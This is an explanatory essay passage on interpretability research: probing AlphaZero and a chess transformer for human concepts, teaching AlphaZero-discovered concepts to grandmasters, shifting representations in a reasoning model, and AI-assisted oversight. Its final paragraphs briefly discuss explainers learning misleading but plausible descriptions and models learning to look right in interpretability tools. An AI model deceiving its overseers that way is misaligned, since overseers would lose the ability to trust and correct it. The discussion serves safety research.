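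A few concepts did become harder to find in AlphaZero as training continued. The match between its internal representations and Stockfish's formula for threats rose as AlphaZero improved, then fell. Stockfish's score for material, which measures the value of each side's pieces, became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero still represented threats, since probes could tell very accurately whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. It may have come to weigh those threats differently from Stockfish. The network may also use this information early and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

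Some apparent gaps between human and machine concepts came from a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero divide the work. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because a separate part of the program works through exchanges of pieces, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself.

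The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Their list of concepts seems to cover mainly the earlier part of the computation. A successful probe also shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the concept, and the network may not use it. AlphaZero is superhuman when its network and search work together, so some of its advantage may come from calculation instead of better concepts.

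Networks that shared concepts did not always favor the same moves. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, experts consider two replies about equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it gave that reply 6% to 8% and the alternative 86% to 89%. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a researcher who had studied one network could easily have predicted the wrong move for another.

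Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a much more general decline in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, and probed it for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time in early layers, but typically 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

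The experiment doesn't test the effect of capability, because it compares layers within one model. The later layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that the earlier layers have already used. A weaker model might show the same decline. To test the effect of capability, researchers would have to compare models of different strengths, or one model at different stages of training, as the AlphaZero study did.

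Lomasov and colleagues also tested the model on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on Chess960, which the researchers take as a sign that the model memorised patterns instead of learning concepts. They describe the drop as 10% to 20%, but their figures show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from the probes, which, like the model, were trained only on ordinary positions.

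### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They first compared AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with those on positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. This is a rough measure, but it suggests that AlphaZero's play involves something that human play does not.

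They then searched for specific concepts.

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. Ideas that matter in such positions are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with continuations it considered worse. They looked for a direction in activation space that scores higher at each step of the preferred line, using as few neurons as possible.
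3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on the others.
4. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from human games.

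As an example of step 2, suppose a layer has three neurons. Over two moves, the preferred line gives activations of (2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and a worse line gives (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Projecting these onto the direction (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the other, so the first neuron alone separates them.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every thousand. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

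Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked through a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then worked through new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
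| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but scores change by whole puzzles, so this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The evidence for a real gain is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

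The cause of the gain is also unclear. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The study did not test this with a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves. Schut and colleagues did make that kind of comparison for the student network, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. They describe the human result as a proof of concept.

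### Learning a concept without being able to state it

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero, playing White, first attacked with the bishop, provoked Black into moving a pawn near the king, and then retreated to the same square. The detour looks pointless until several moves later, when AlphaZero can give up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White would be losing after this sacrifice if the pawn move had not weakened Black's king.

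Players know both ideas in this plan, weakening a king's defences and sacrificing a queen, but they rarely combine them in such a position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero matches ideas to positions differently. A model's unfamiliar concepts may often be new combinations of familiar ones.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. But the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of the concept have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to use the concept without anyone being able to define it, which would fall short of readability.

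People can therefore sometimes learn concepts they lack. Del Rivo imagines a modern physicist who travels to the year 500 with a box of electronics and can't explain how they work. People then lacked the concepts, but their descendants learned them after centuries of preparation and new mathematics. Other concepts might be impossible for anyone to learn. The direction that predicts illness in dogs, for example, may have no description short enough for a person to learn.

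The AlphaZero study can't show how common each kind is. It kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, which probably made them easier for people too. It also relied on some of the best chess players in the world. A concept that a world champion can partly learn from a few puzzles may still be too hard for most people. An auditor of a general model would need comparable expertise in every field where the model surpasses people.

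Even so, the chess experiment supports an old hope for interpretability, because it is a small working example of "microscope AI". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* described this approach in 2019, in which people train a model to predict and then learn from its internals instead of letting it act.

### Training that depends less on people

Language models get most of their concepts from human text, and that link could weaken in several ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A model rewarded for correct answers doesn't have to reach them through human concepts. AlphaZero learned this way from the start and still acquired many human concepts, but in a game whose pieces and rules people had defined.

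Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are trained on human text and then with reinforcement learning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied how one of them, QwQ-32B, represents a problem as it works. The task was to rearrange stacks of blocks using four actions, such as picking up a block. In a disguised version, unrelated words replaced the action names, so "attack" might mean "pick up". QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about 35% of those with the first set of disguised names.

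The researchers recorded the activations wherever the model wrote the name of an action, and subtracted the average over all four actions to leave what was distinctive about each. As the model worked, its representations of different actions moved apart, while its representations of the same action under different names became more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. By then, its representation of "attack" had largely become one of picking up a block.

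To test whether this mattered, Kharlapenko and colleagues took representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. Representations averaged over many sets of names worked best, which suggests that the action itself helped rather than any particular word.

These findings count against fixed labels, because an auditor who labelled a direction "attack" at the start of a problem would misread it a few thousand tokens later. People could still understand the new meaning, but the puzzle partly guaranteed this, since the researchers knew all four actions in advance and looked only for those.

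Reinforcement learning does not seem to have caused the reshaping. The researchers ran QwQ-32B's written reasoning through the model it was built from, which had not had this training, and that model's representations changed in much the same way, only a little more slowly. The training may mainly have led the model to write enough to use an ability it already had. This result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, and much longer reinforcement learning could have other effects.

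A second way to weaken the link is to train models on data that other models make. In the chess study, after 50 passes through a small set of AlphaZero's examples, the student network reached a level on those concepts that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Machine-made examples can therefore pass on a concept efficiently even if it is rare in human games. If a strong language model writes training text for its successors, they might likewise pick up concepts that no person has written about. Much machine-made text will also repeat human concepts, so the effect depends on what the data contains.

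The third is reasoning that a model does not write out, as when AlphaZero's network seems to look one move ahead for checkmate. Such reasoning can still use human concepts, but an auditor has only the model's activations to study. When QwQ-32B works through a puzzle in writing, a researcher can also compare its activations with the text, which is a valuable check.

### Readers that improve too

People could use AI systems to help them read a stronger model. Hubinger suggested in 2019 that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up with such a model even if an unaided one would fall behind. The agents in Goodfire's experiments already write descriptions of neurons that predict the neurons' activity fairly well. If AI systems get better at explaining features as fast as they acquire new ones, models might stay readable after they surpass human ability.

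Explanations of concepts that people lack are hard to check. The usual test is whether a second model can predict a feature's activity from its description. This works well for concepts people have, but for one they lack, the second model might succeed because it has learned the same concept and can recognise it from a hint. A vague description such as "long-term pressure on the king" could pass the test with another chess network and still tell a human player almost nothing about the feature.

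Training the explainer on human approval could make matters worse. People can judge whether a description sounds plausible more easily than whether it is true, so the explainer may learn to produce the descriptions they expect. This is the same problem as the reporter that describes what a person watching the video would believe. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes a similar warning by Olah and co-authors that training a model on human feedback about its internals might teach it to look right in the researchers' tools when it isn't. Del Rivo adds that unfamiliar concepts make deception easier, because people can't tell an honest explanation of something they don't understand from a misleading one.

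People can check some explanations without fully understanding them. They can change a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They can also play what Olah's team called the auditing game, in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another tries to find the change using only interpretability tools. An AI explainer that reliably won this game would deserve some trust. But people would have chosen the changes, so winning would mainly show that the explainer can find things people already know how to describe.

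Chess offers a better test, because a player who understands a new concept should find better moves, and a strong engine can judge those moves. Researchers could use the same approach wherever outcomes provide an independent score. For example, they could check whether an explanation of a model's medical predictions helps doctors make better ones. This would be much harder for a model's concepts of honesty or harm, which only people and other models can judge.
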